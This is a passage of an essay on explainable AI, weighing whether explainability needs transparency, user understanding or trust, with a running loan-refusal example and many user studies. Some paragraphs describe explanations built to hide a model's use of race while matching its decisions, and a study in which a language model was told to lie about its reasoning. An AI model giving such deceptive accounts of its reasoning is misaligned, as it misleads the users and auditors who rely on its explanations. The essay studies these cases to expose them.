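Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, did test both, using a bike-rental model deliberately trained on too little data. For example, it predicted higher demand in strong wind. The 42 participants saw graphs of the model's logic and predicted demand more accurately than it did, with an average error of 99 bikes compared with the model's 121. They answered 48 per cent of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing, and found the regions with large errors 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent from guessing. But everyone saw the graphs, so the experiment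 cannot show how much they helped. Participants also knew from the start that the model was flawed and received feedback while they practised, and most people can guess that strong wind reduces demand for bikes.

The clearest benefit comes from a small study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), in which eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. When the specialists used the AI to review their work, "transparent" assistance improved their median performance by about 30 per cent over assistance without explanations. But they saw post-hoc attributions of the kind the engineer computes for Ruth, not the network's mechanism, so the result supports good explanations rather than visible inner workings.

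People may also be able to predict the outputs of a network whose inner workings they cannot see. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of small neural networks with the help of surrogate models. Linear weights helped most with a network that rated wine, where the features had a roughly linear effect, while a decision tree helped most with one that classified mushrooms. The tree was harder to remember than to read. A model's form therefore doesn't determine how well people can simulate it.

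### Checking an explanation against the mechanism

Transparency may also be necessary because, without access to the mechanism, perhaps nobody can tell whether a post-hoc explanation is true. Lipton warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible falsehoods, intentionally or not. Rudin argues for intrinsically interpretable models partly because of the same worry.

Explanations can mislead even when every statement in them is true. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It used only race and gender, predicting that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The 83 participants saw varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail, such as the size of the dataset and the results of similar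 candidates. Some also learned that the model was 93.7 per cent accurate, but not that predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 per cent accurate.

Participants who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 reported a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, although anyone able to read the model would have found it at once.

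An auditor could also have found it from outside, by changing only the race on a Black man's application and seeing the prediction flip. The bank can check its counterfactual for Ruth in the same way. Such statements describe what the model does, so people can test them without looking inside it.

Outside tests can check whole sets of explanations too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from a model's explanations alone and measures how well it predicts. The score is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The opaque model scored 0.917, an interpretable model trained on the same task scored 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations scored 0.895. The explanations therefore conveyed almost as much about the task as the interpretable model did.

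The same approach can expose false explanations. In one case, reading the wrong entry in a method's output reversed every local explanation, much as the letter reversed the effect of Ruth's credit history. The surrogate then did worse than one that always predicted the average, which revealed the error without access to the mechanism.

Outside testing has two limits. An auditor can try only some of the possible cases (30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion) and may miss a rule that applies only to a rare combination of features. Comparing answers also cannot test a claim about *how* the model reached them, which is why researchers had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to check its account of adding 36 and 59.

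This is a good argument for giving someone access to the model, but not for showing it to everyone who needs an explanation. The bank could let the auditor inspect the model in confidence and send applicants only the reasons for their refusals. The auditor could then check those reasons on the applicants' behalf.

An explanation can be true even if nobody has verified it or seen the model's mechanism, but whatever produces it must respond to the model. The SHAP values for Ruth come from running the bank's model on her application, and a different model would generally have given different values. SHAP therefore has the connection to the model that the letter's false sentence lacked, without anyone seeing inside the model. Access to the mechanism can help people know that an explanation is true.

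An auditor who has every parameter of a large neural network may still not know what any of them does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that research on networks' internals can expose the fault behind a bad output and suggest how to correct it. To do this, researchers must make claims that an experiment could refute. For instance, if they think a certain component causes an error, they can alter it and see whether the error goes away. The paper finds that work on causes and mechanisms makes such claims more often than work that mainly builds intuitions, but it rates these claims as only weakly to moderately falsifiable and describes cases in which causal methods break down.

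Information from inside a network doesn't always help users either. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing chatbots for emotional support misjudged 11 of the 15 personality traits that the researchers could analyse. A display that predicted these traits from the network's internal activity made the designers trust the system more, but it did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers had expected.

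By 2026, researchers could sometimes establish how a large model performs a particular task, but nobody could step through the whole model, say what each parameter means or prove what its training would produce. If explainability required even one of Lipton's levels of transparency, nothing about such a model would be explainable, including Gemma's misreading of a piece of code, which Karvonen and colleagues explained by renaming two inputs.

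## Whether users must understand the explanation

An explanation that shows a programmer at once how the names of two inputs misled Gemma means little to someone who has never read code. Doran and colleagues drew a diagram in which traits such as confidence and fairness depend on both the machine and its user. For example, a person's confidence in an interpretable system depends on whether they can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. To judge whether the system is fair, they also have to know what society considers fair.

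Understanding also depends on both the system and the user. If Ruth cannot understand why the bank refused her, the cause may be the model, the explanation, or a mismatch between the explanation and what she knows or wants to find out.

### How the model limits what people can understand

The number of inputs affects transparency and limits how much a short explanation can cover. The bank's model has five features, so a letter that names two of them may account for most of Ruth's score. If a model had 500 features and each contributed a little, a letter naming the two largest contributors could be accurate and still leave nearly all of the score unexplained.

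Meaningful inputs make an explanation easier to understand, but not more faithful to the model. Suppose one feature were "component 7", a mathematical blend of income, rent and postcode. The statement "component 7 raised your score" could match the model perfectly. The engineer who built the component would understand that statement, but Ruth would not.

Non-linearity makes a simple explanation less faithful. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could interpret a deep network, which transforms its inputs through non-linear steps. Suppose the ratio of loan to income has no effect on the bank's score up to 30 per cent, and each percentage point above that adds 0.014. If Ruth cut her request from 12,000 to 9,000, the ratio would drop from 40 to 30 per cent and her score from 0.41 to 0.27, so the bank would lend. Cutting the request further, to 6,000, would leave the score at 0.27. A straight-line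 summary of the whole range from 12,000 to 6,000 would assign 0.007 to each percentage point. Using that summary, Ruth would calculate a score of 0.34 for a loan of 9,000 and wrongly conclude that the bank would still refuse her.

A model's size mainly affects its transparency and need not affect whether Ruth understands why she was refused a loan. The explanation "If you had asked for 8,000, we would have lent you the money" is just as easy to read whether the model has a few parameters or a billion.

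Finally, some systems produce words or labels along with their decisions. Doran and colleagues treat the comprehensibility of such systems as a matter of degree, partly because some users accept looser connections between the words and the input than others do. Text can help people who cannot read a chart, but it does not make an explanation more accurate. It can also make people feel they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding by an average of 0.47 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a moderate effect. These ratings do not show whether the participants understood anything new.

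### One explanation, four readers

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) divides the people with an interest in a system into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and the deployers who decide where to introduce it. Under this division, Ruth is an affected party, and the user is a loan officer who sees the model's score and decides whether to follow it. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that recommend explainable AI to meet these groups' needs, but most of them only assert that it works.

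The loan officer needs to know when to rely on the model, the engineer needs to find its faults, and the auditor needs to know how it treats applicants in general. Ruth wants to reapply successfully. The table shows how well three accurate explanations would serve each of the four.

| Explanation | Ruth | Engineer | Auditor | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Had you asked for 8,000, we would have lent" | Works, because she can ask for less | Fails, because it does not locate a fault | Fails, because it covers one applicant | Fails, because it does not show whether the score is sensible |
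| The breakdown of her score by feature | Fails unless someone explains the numbers | Works if the fault affects her case | Fails, because it covers one applicant | Works if the officer knows that one of the facts is wrong |
| Charts of how each feature affects scores across all applicants | Fails, because she cannot tell which change would be enough | Works if a fault shows up as an odd bend in a curve | Works for general patterns | Helps a little, by showing which facts to check |

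An explanation can also meet one of a person's needs but not another. Suppose Ruth has held her job for eight years, but her file lists eight months. She can learn how to get a loan from the sentence about asking for 8,000, which is true of the model, but it gives her no reason to suspect the error. To contest the refusal, she needs to know that her time in the job counted against her and that the bank used a figure of eight months.

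### Understanding as a set of abilities

It is hard to say whether any of these people has understood the model without some account of what understanding is. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe it through what a person can do. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, roughly from the least to the most demanding:

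- **Recognising** what a piece of information stands for, such as knowing that 0.41 is an estimated chance of default.
- **Assessing** whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or unreasonable.
- **Predicting** roughly what the system will do with a given input.
- **Intervening** to reach a goal, either by changing what goes into the system or by changing the system itself.
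- **Explaining** what caused an output, or how the system's parts work together to produce it.
- **Designing** a system that meets given requirements, by specifying its parts and how they work. Training a neural network does not count, because the developer does not specify how it will function.

The order is not strict, since an engineer may be able to explain every step of a calculation but know too little about lending to assess whether the result is reasonable. Speith and colleagues also do not think that explanations should always aim for the most demanding abilities. In their example, an AI system ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant needs to assess whether the decision was fair and to intervene by changing her application so that she does better next time. An auditor needs to assess the system's overall statistics and predict that it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness.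 A developer who has to correct an unfair system needs to intervene on the system itself. The same abilities would suit Ruth, the bank's auditor and the bank's engineer, respectively.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, by Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. Sokol and Flach distinguish functional from structural understanding, using the example of a light switch. Most people have the functional understanding that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, but fewer have the structural understanding needed to explain the circuit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that a functional understanding of how outputs vary with inputs may be enough for most users in many situations. It would be enough for Ruth if she only wanted to reapply.

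Speith and colleagues discuss several objections, two of which come from the philosopher Krishnan's criticism of the whole debate. Krishnan argues that abilities result from interpretability and are not what it consists of. The same could be true of understanding, since a person who understood the model but could not speak would be unable to explain it aloud. Conversely, a person might recite a memorised explanation or guess the model's outputs by luck without understanding the model. Speith and colleagues reply that they are offering a useful way to study understanding, not a definition of it. They also doubt that reciting and guessing count as explaining and predicting, and suggest that researchers ask people to rephrase an explanation or predict many altered cases. This approach seems good enough for the bank, which can observe what applicants can do but not what goes on in their minds.

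Krishnan's other objection is that researchers should stop trying to define understanding and instead directly pursue what people want from it, such as fairness. The bank could make its model fairer without explaining it to anyone. But Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and people being able to know that it is fair, and explanations mainly help with the second. If the model is fair but Ruth has no way of knowing that, she cannot tell that she has no grounds for complaint.

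### Feeling that one understands

Hoffman and colleagues separate several things that researchers might measure to find out whether an explanation has worked:

- **Goodness** is a judgement of the explanation itself. Researchers who did not create the explanation go through a checklist, without reference to any particular user.
- **Satisfaction** is how far users feel that they understand the system after receiving the explanation.
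- **The mental model** is what users actually believe about how the system works. Researchers can have them predict its outputs, draw a diagram of it or find the mistakes in a faulty explanation.
- **Performance** is how well people do with the system, including how well the two do their task together.

Hoffman and colleagues expect better mental models to improve performance, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. They also recommend testing a mental model in more than one way, because the results may conflict. In one study they cite, people controlled a simulated factory well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong.

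Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, since researchers only have to ask. Satisfaction ratings may also reveal very poor explanations. Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good explanations of things such as cruise control, along with bad ones that were deliberately sparse, partly irrelevant and partly incorrect. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, though a test this small is weak evidence. Researchers sometimes treat such ratings as a measure of understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that did this by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand what the system is thinking".

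Two recent experiments show why this is risky. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should claim Social Security to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants first practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. A third received no explanations. Another third received empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received informative ones, for example that this person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. All participants then faced ten new scenarios without help.

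| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.52 |

The informative explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the empty ones, but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. Surveying applicants would therefore be a poor way for the bank to find out whether its letters contain useful information.

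The experiment has some limits. The informative group's advantage over the group without explanations was statistically significant when measured by the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but not when measured by their errors. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves to reflect the rules of an online pension calculator, so participants were learning about pensions as much as about an AI system. At least one rating was informative, since participants who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors.

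Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested understanding of a system's decisions more directly. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band that marked the important stretch. The researchers shifted this band so that it overlapped with the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and each participant saw only one level. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 more, where guessing would have been right about half the time.

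| Overlap with the correct stretch | Decisions predicted correctly | Participants who named the AI's rule | Participants who said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

When the explanations were least correct, more than a third of participants said they understood the AI, although the group predicted its decisions little better than chance and only two people could name its rule. Across the whole experiment, people's ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to how well they predicted the AI's decisions. The relationship was somewhat stronger when the explanations were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were misleading, which is when a bank would most need a warning.

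The results also support treating understanding as several abilities. With fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, but only 12 of them named the right rule. Some of the others may have learned to use the coloured band without working out what the AI was doing, or been unable to put the rule into words. Baer and colleagues used an artificial task with no real AI model, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about loan decisions.

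People can also understand an explanation without feeling confident. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. Ruth might learn what she needs from a letter and still feel unsure of herself.

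A person may understand an explanation perfectly and still not understand the system. Some of Baer's participants could have accurately described what a misplaced band showed them and still got the AI's rule wrong. Likewise, Ruth would easily understand the letter that said her long credit history had counted against her. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a related problem, in which people want information that an explanation lacks and may fill the gap with assumptions. It cites an argument that simplified explanations of single decisions can lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model.

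### Whether this makes explainability subjective

Even if a system can be explainable to an engineer but not to Ruth, explainability need not be a matter of opinion, because a property can depend on other facts about people. For example, the legibility of a road sign from 100 metres depends on drivers' eyesight, but engineers can measure legibility, and a driver who feels sure of having read the sign may be wrong.

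The bank could test its letters in a similar way. It might recruit 200 people representative of the target group, give half of them a real letter about an invented case and the other half an empty one, and ask them all which of several changes would have led to a loan. It could then check their answers by running the model, so the result would not depend on whether anyone liked the letter.

Testing still leaves choices about whom to test and how to group them. The bank could make its letters look better by testing them on finance graduates, so participants have to resemble the people who will receive the letters. The group may also be too varied to have a typical member. When given fully correct explanations, Baer's participants tended to predict either very well or little better than chance, so the average of 69 per cent describes few of them. Langer and colleagues accept that their classes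 may need dividing, for example into novices and experts.

Someone must also decide what share of people have to pass. Hoffman and colleagues point out that measuring performance does not determine what counts as good enough. A 90 per cent success rate might be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines. Similarly, people may disagree about whether 60 or 90 per cent of applicants should be able to understand a refusal. But once they agree on a group, a task and a pass mark, whether the letters pass is a question of fact.

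Calling a system "explainable" conveys little unless it is clear who can understand it. Almost any system qualifies if one person understanding something about it is enough, because its developers usually understand some of what it does, while no system can be understood by everyone. The context may make clear who is meant, as when a bank tells applicants that its decisions are explainable. Calling a system *unexplainable* can be more informative, because it may mean that nobody can understand it. It still helps to ask why, because a company's staff may understand a model that the company keeps secret.

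What is explained matters just as much. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, asked 84 people about the software they had used most recently and identified 315 things that needed explaining. Some concerned the algorithm, but others concerned how to do something, such as quote a group message in a reply. Even a perfect account of the algorithm would not help someone who wanted to know how to quote a message.

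In their version of the necessity claim, Emamirad and colleagues list understanding as a property but do not specify who must understand what. Apart from the verbal disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues, the requirement is plausible once both are specified: a system is explainable to a group in some respect only if the group's typical members could come to understand that aspect from an explanation someone can give them. They need not actually understand it, so the bank's system does not stop being explainable to applicants if Ruth throws her letter away unread.

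## Whether the system must be trusted or trustworthy

People can understand a system and still conclude that nobody should use it. If an explainable system must be trustworthy, whether this one counts as explainable depends on what "trustworthiness" means. It could mean that the system deserves to be relied on, that the explanation deserves to be believed, or that users actually trust the system.

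Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if they came to believe it.

People's trust in a system doesn't always match its trustworthiness. A judge may trust a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly person may distrust a navigation system despite knowing that it works. "Works properly" can also mean more than meeting the written requirements, since a hiring system has to be fair even if fairness isn't one of them. Because of condition (b), a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

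### A readable model that doctors should not follow

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers also tried a method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

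The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a doctor who followed the rule would have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew ways to correct this, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a fixed weight. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

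Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with GA2M, the additive model that Emamirad and colleagues marked only for understanding. They used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. The finished model consisted of 56 terms, which doctors could view as graphs of one feature or heat maps of two. Each term contributes some points for a given patient. The model adds these to a baseline and converts the total, s, into a probability of death:

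p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. If having asthma took off 0.3 points, for example, the total would be −2.5 and the risk 7.6 per cent. Anyone who looked at the asthma graph would see that it showed the effect in the wrong direction.

GA2M learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the chest-pain pattern went unnoticed in the 1990s because the rule-based system never produced a rule about it, although the neural network had probably learned it.

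Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test set came from the same records and their outcomes also reflected the care they had received. GA2M ranked patients by risk better than the four other models in the comparison.

The model was therefore explainable before anyone corrected it, but it was not trustworthy. Doctors could make it more trustworthy by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. That would not make it more explainable, because they could already read the graph and had to read it to know what to correct.

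Trustworthiness also depends on what people use a model for. A hospital might reasonably use the uncorrected model to forecast deaths among pneumonia patients who receive the usual care, but not to decide whom to send home. If explainability required trustworthiness, the model would be explainable to the hospital's planners but not to its doctors, even though both read the same graphs.

### Explanations that deserve belief

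*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that the papers it covered rarely discussed whether explanations themselves were accurate or reliable. If an explanation is trustworthy because it is accurate, then its trustworthiness is the same property as its fidelity, and Emamirad and colleagues have listed that property twice.

But a high fidelity score is not enough, because a surrogate can match a model's decisions while using different features, as the tree that checked only for renting did. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match every decision and still cite a harmless feature in place of an objectionable one, if the two always have the same value as each other.

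Features rarely match so exactly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also show how well a misleading explanation can do when they don't. Its rate of disagreement with the model is at most

L + 2r + a

Here L is the rate of disagreement for the best explanation of any kind, and r is how often the original model disagrees with the best model that cannot use the objectionable features. The term a is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the explanation of that second model. If L is 2 per cent and r and a are 1 per cent each, someone can write an explanation that never mentions race and disagrees with a racially biased model in no more than 5 per cent of cases.

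Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested such explanations on law students who knew something about bail. In a survey, 47 students said a bail model should most avoid using race and gender, and should most use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers built a model that did the reverse. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

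| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with the court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students' comments also confirm that race and gender mattered most to them. Another six students could explore several explanations and ask how the model treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model.

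The two explanations that convinced the students do not deserve belief, because they leave out features that affected the decisions. They fall below the minimum standard of fidelity despite their scores.

An explanation can also be accurate even when people have no good reason to believe it. If the bank had lied in earlier letters, Ruth might sensibly doubt a true one and learn nothing from it. She would need assurance that it was true, perhaps from the auditor. The bank has a duty to provide that assurance, but the engineer could still explain the loan model without it, because the bank's record of lying is not a fact about the model.

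### Whether users have to trust the system

Lakkaraju and Bastani's results also count against requiring users' trust for explainability. Nearly all the students who read the model's complete rules rejected it, while most of those who saw a misleading explanation accepted it. If explainability required trust, the model would be explainable mainly to students who had seen the misleading explanation.

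An explanation with no content may even make people trust a system more. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. A third group learned how the app used her age, weight and height, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

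| Explanations | Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | Felt they understood how it processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 5 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues adapted Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94 per cent with a real reason.

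The diet experiment was too small for Eiband and colleagues to run statistical tests, and all the participants had a background in IT. Empty or false explanations don't always make people trust or follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants reported less trust in a language model that researchers had told to lie about its reasoning.

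Trust is therefore a poor sign that an explanation has worked. An explanation can also work without producing trust, because people can understand a system and still distrust it. The law students who read the bail model did, and a larger experiment provides another example.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert recruited 327 people for *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019) and kept the results of 286. Each participant judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the help of a classifier that was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some saw the four words that most influenced the classifier's decision on each tweet, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no explanation. Participants then answered a 19-item questionnaire about trust, and the table gives their average scores.

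| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust most, and explanations never raised trust. Faithful explanations lowered trust in the best classifier, perhaps because people expected it to reason as they did and the highlighted words disappointed them. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result in image classification, where participants underestimated a system's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to humans. If explainability required trust, a company could make a system more explainable by removing a faithful explanation that lowered trust.

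Papenmeier and colleagues trained their worst classifier on reversed labels, so it gave the opposite answer to their best one. The explanation "It flags harmless tweets and passes offensive ones" is easy to understand and true of nearly everything the classifier did. It is an excellent explanation, and it gives people good reason not to follow the classifier's advice.

A trust condition would also have to specify whether trust means what people say or what they do. With the 97 per cent classifier, people who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than people who saw none. But they changed a correct answer to match the classifier's mistake in 36 per cent of the cases where they could have done so, compared with 6 per cent for those without explanations. The classifier made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to do this, so the difference is uncertain. Papenmeier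 and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and want further tests of it.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the only or the main factor.

The effect on trust may depend on the form of the explanation. Ruth learns from a point counterfactual that she would have got a loan of 8,000, and from an interval counterfactual that any amount within a range would have been acceptable. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only people shown intervals relied on the system significantly more than people shown no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

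A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since some people may use explanations because they already trust a system. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who checked the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less. One participant said they had checked the system's claims because they did not trust it.

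Experiments that add explanations avoid this problem, but a rise in trust may still be unwarranted. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the language model's explanations also raised people's reported trust, partly by making them feel they understood more, and that feeling can be mistaken.

A more recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), examines people's performance rather than their trust in the system. It found that people did better with explainable AI than with no help, but that the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

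### How explanations contribute to trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues were not surprised that experiments on trust gave mixed results. An explanation can't increase the trust of someone who already trusts the system completely, and it may make no difference to someone who can't understand it. It may also reveal a fault, in which case trust ought to fall.

They recommend that designers aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. Designers can largely control whether a system works properly and what evidence comes with it, but they have little control over a user's past experiences or what the user's friends think of AI. A trustworthy system that few people trust is also usually better than an untrustworthy one that many people trust, particularly in a courtroom.

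Explanations contribute through condition (b), because an accurate explanation can help a person understand a system well enough to be justified in believing that it works. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical point. Experiments can show whether people feel justified in a belief, but whether they *are* justified is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge.

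The pneumonia networks of the 1990s show why condition (b) matters. Even if the researchers had removed the asthma pattern and the networks had no other fault, nobody would have had good grounds to believe they were free of faults. The networks were untrustworthy partly because people could not understand them.

On this account, explainability can help make a system trustworthy. Under the necessity claim, a system must be trustworthy to be explainable. This seems to reverse the relationship, as it did with the view, reported by Lipton, that interpretability is a prerequisite for trust.

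Trust in a system can also be justified without an explanation. Jacovi et al. (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish intrinsic trust, which rests on the reasoning people can observe in a system, from extrinsic trust, which rests on its outward behaviour. A loan officer might be justified in relying on an opaque model after ten years of good results. But a good record can mislead when people use a system in a new way. Doctors could not have learned from the uncorrected pneumonia model's record of accurate predictions what happens to asthma patients who stay at home.

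### Explanations as a means to warranted reliance

Someone could defend the necessity claim by pointing to the purpose of explanations. The loan officer wants an explanation to help decide whether to follow the model's score. If no explanation of the model could ever justify following its score, the explanations can't serve that purpose, and it seems wrong to call the model explainable.

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) offers a philosophical basis for such a view. It builds on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", or roughly, relying on something without watching over it, and connects the justification of an AI's trustworthiness with the need to monitor it. One could add that a medical system's explanations would be pointless if they never gave doctors a good reason to check the system less.

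But explanations can also give doctors a good reason to check a system more, or to stop using it. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count both justified trust and justified mistrust as good outcomes, because either one helps people decide which tasks to give to a machine. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) likewise describes using explanations both to recognise correct predictions and to recognise when not to trust a prediction. An explanation can therefore serve its purpose even when the system it explains isn't trustworthy.

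Suppose the bank's model ignored the application and drew a random number between 0 and 1. No accurate explanation could justify relying on it. But a loan officer who was told "it draws a random number, and the bank refuses anyone who gets more than 0.30" would know to ignore the score and complain to the managers.

The appeal to purpose therefore supports requiring explanations to be able to help people judge whether to rely on a system. The diet app's empty sentences fail this requirement, and so do the bail explanations that hid the use of race. The bail model itself passes, because its rules gave the students what they needed to reject it. An explanation will usually meet the requirement, whether or not the system deserves reliance, if it is right about what made a difference and its target group can understand it and has reason to believe it.

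Even this requirement applies only to people who have to decide whether to rely on the system. Ruth doesn't have to, because the bank has already decided for her. She wants to know how to get a loan, and she can learn that from "had you asked for 8,000, we would have lent", even if the bank ought to scrap the model.

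## Whether one system can have all the properties at once

The sentence about borrowing 8,000 only has to be right about one change to one application. A far more demanding explanation would reproduce everything a system does and still be easy to understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that a capable system in a complex setting cannot have one. According to their theorem, four conditions cannot all hold at once:

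- The environment is complex, in the sense that only a long computer program could produce the right outputs from the inputs.
- The system performs well enough for practical use.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.
- People can interpret the explanation.

Giving up one condition can make the other three achievable. A system that only has to copy its input can do so perfectly and be explained completely in one line. A file of all a language model's parameters, like the printout of the bank's model, is completely faithful but unreadable. A short decision tree is faithful and readable but may predict less well. Methods such as LIME give up complete fidelity.

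### The inequality

For an input x and the right output y, the inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

With logarithms to base 2, every term is a number of bits.

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives to y. The term −log Q(y | x) is a penalty for poor performance. It is zero if the system is certain of y, and it grows as the probability falls.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with x. A fixed program must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output from e, to any precision. |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that one character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text.
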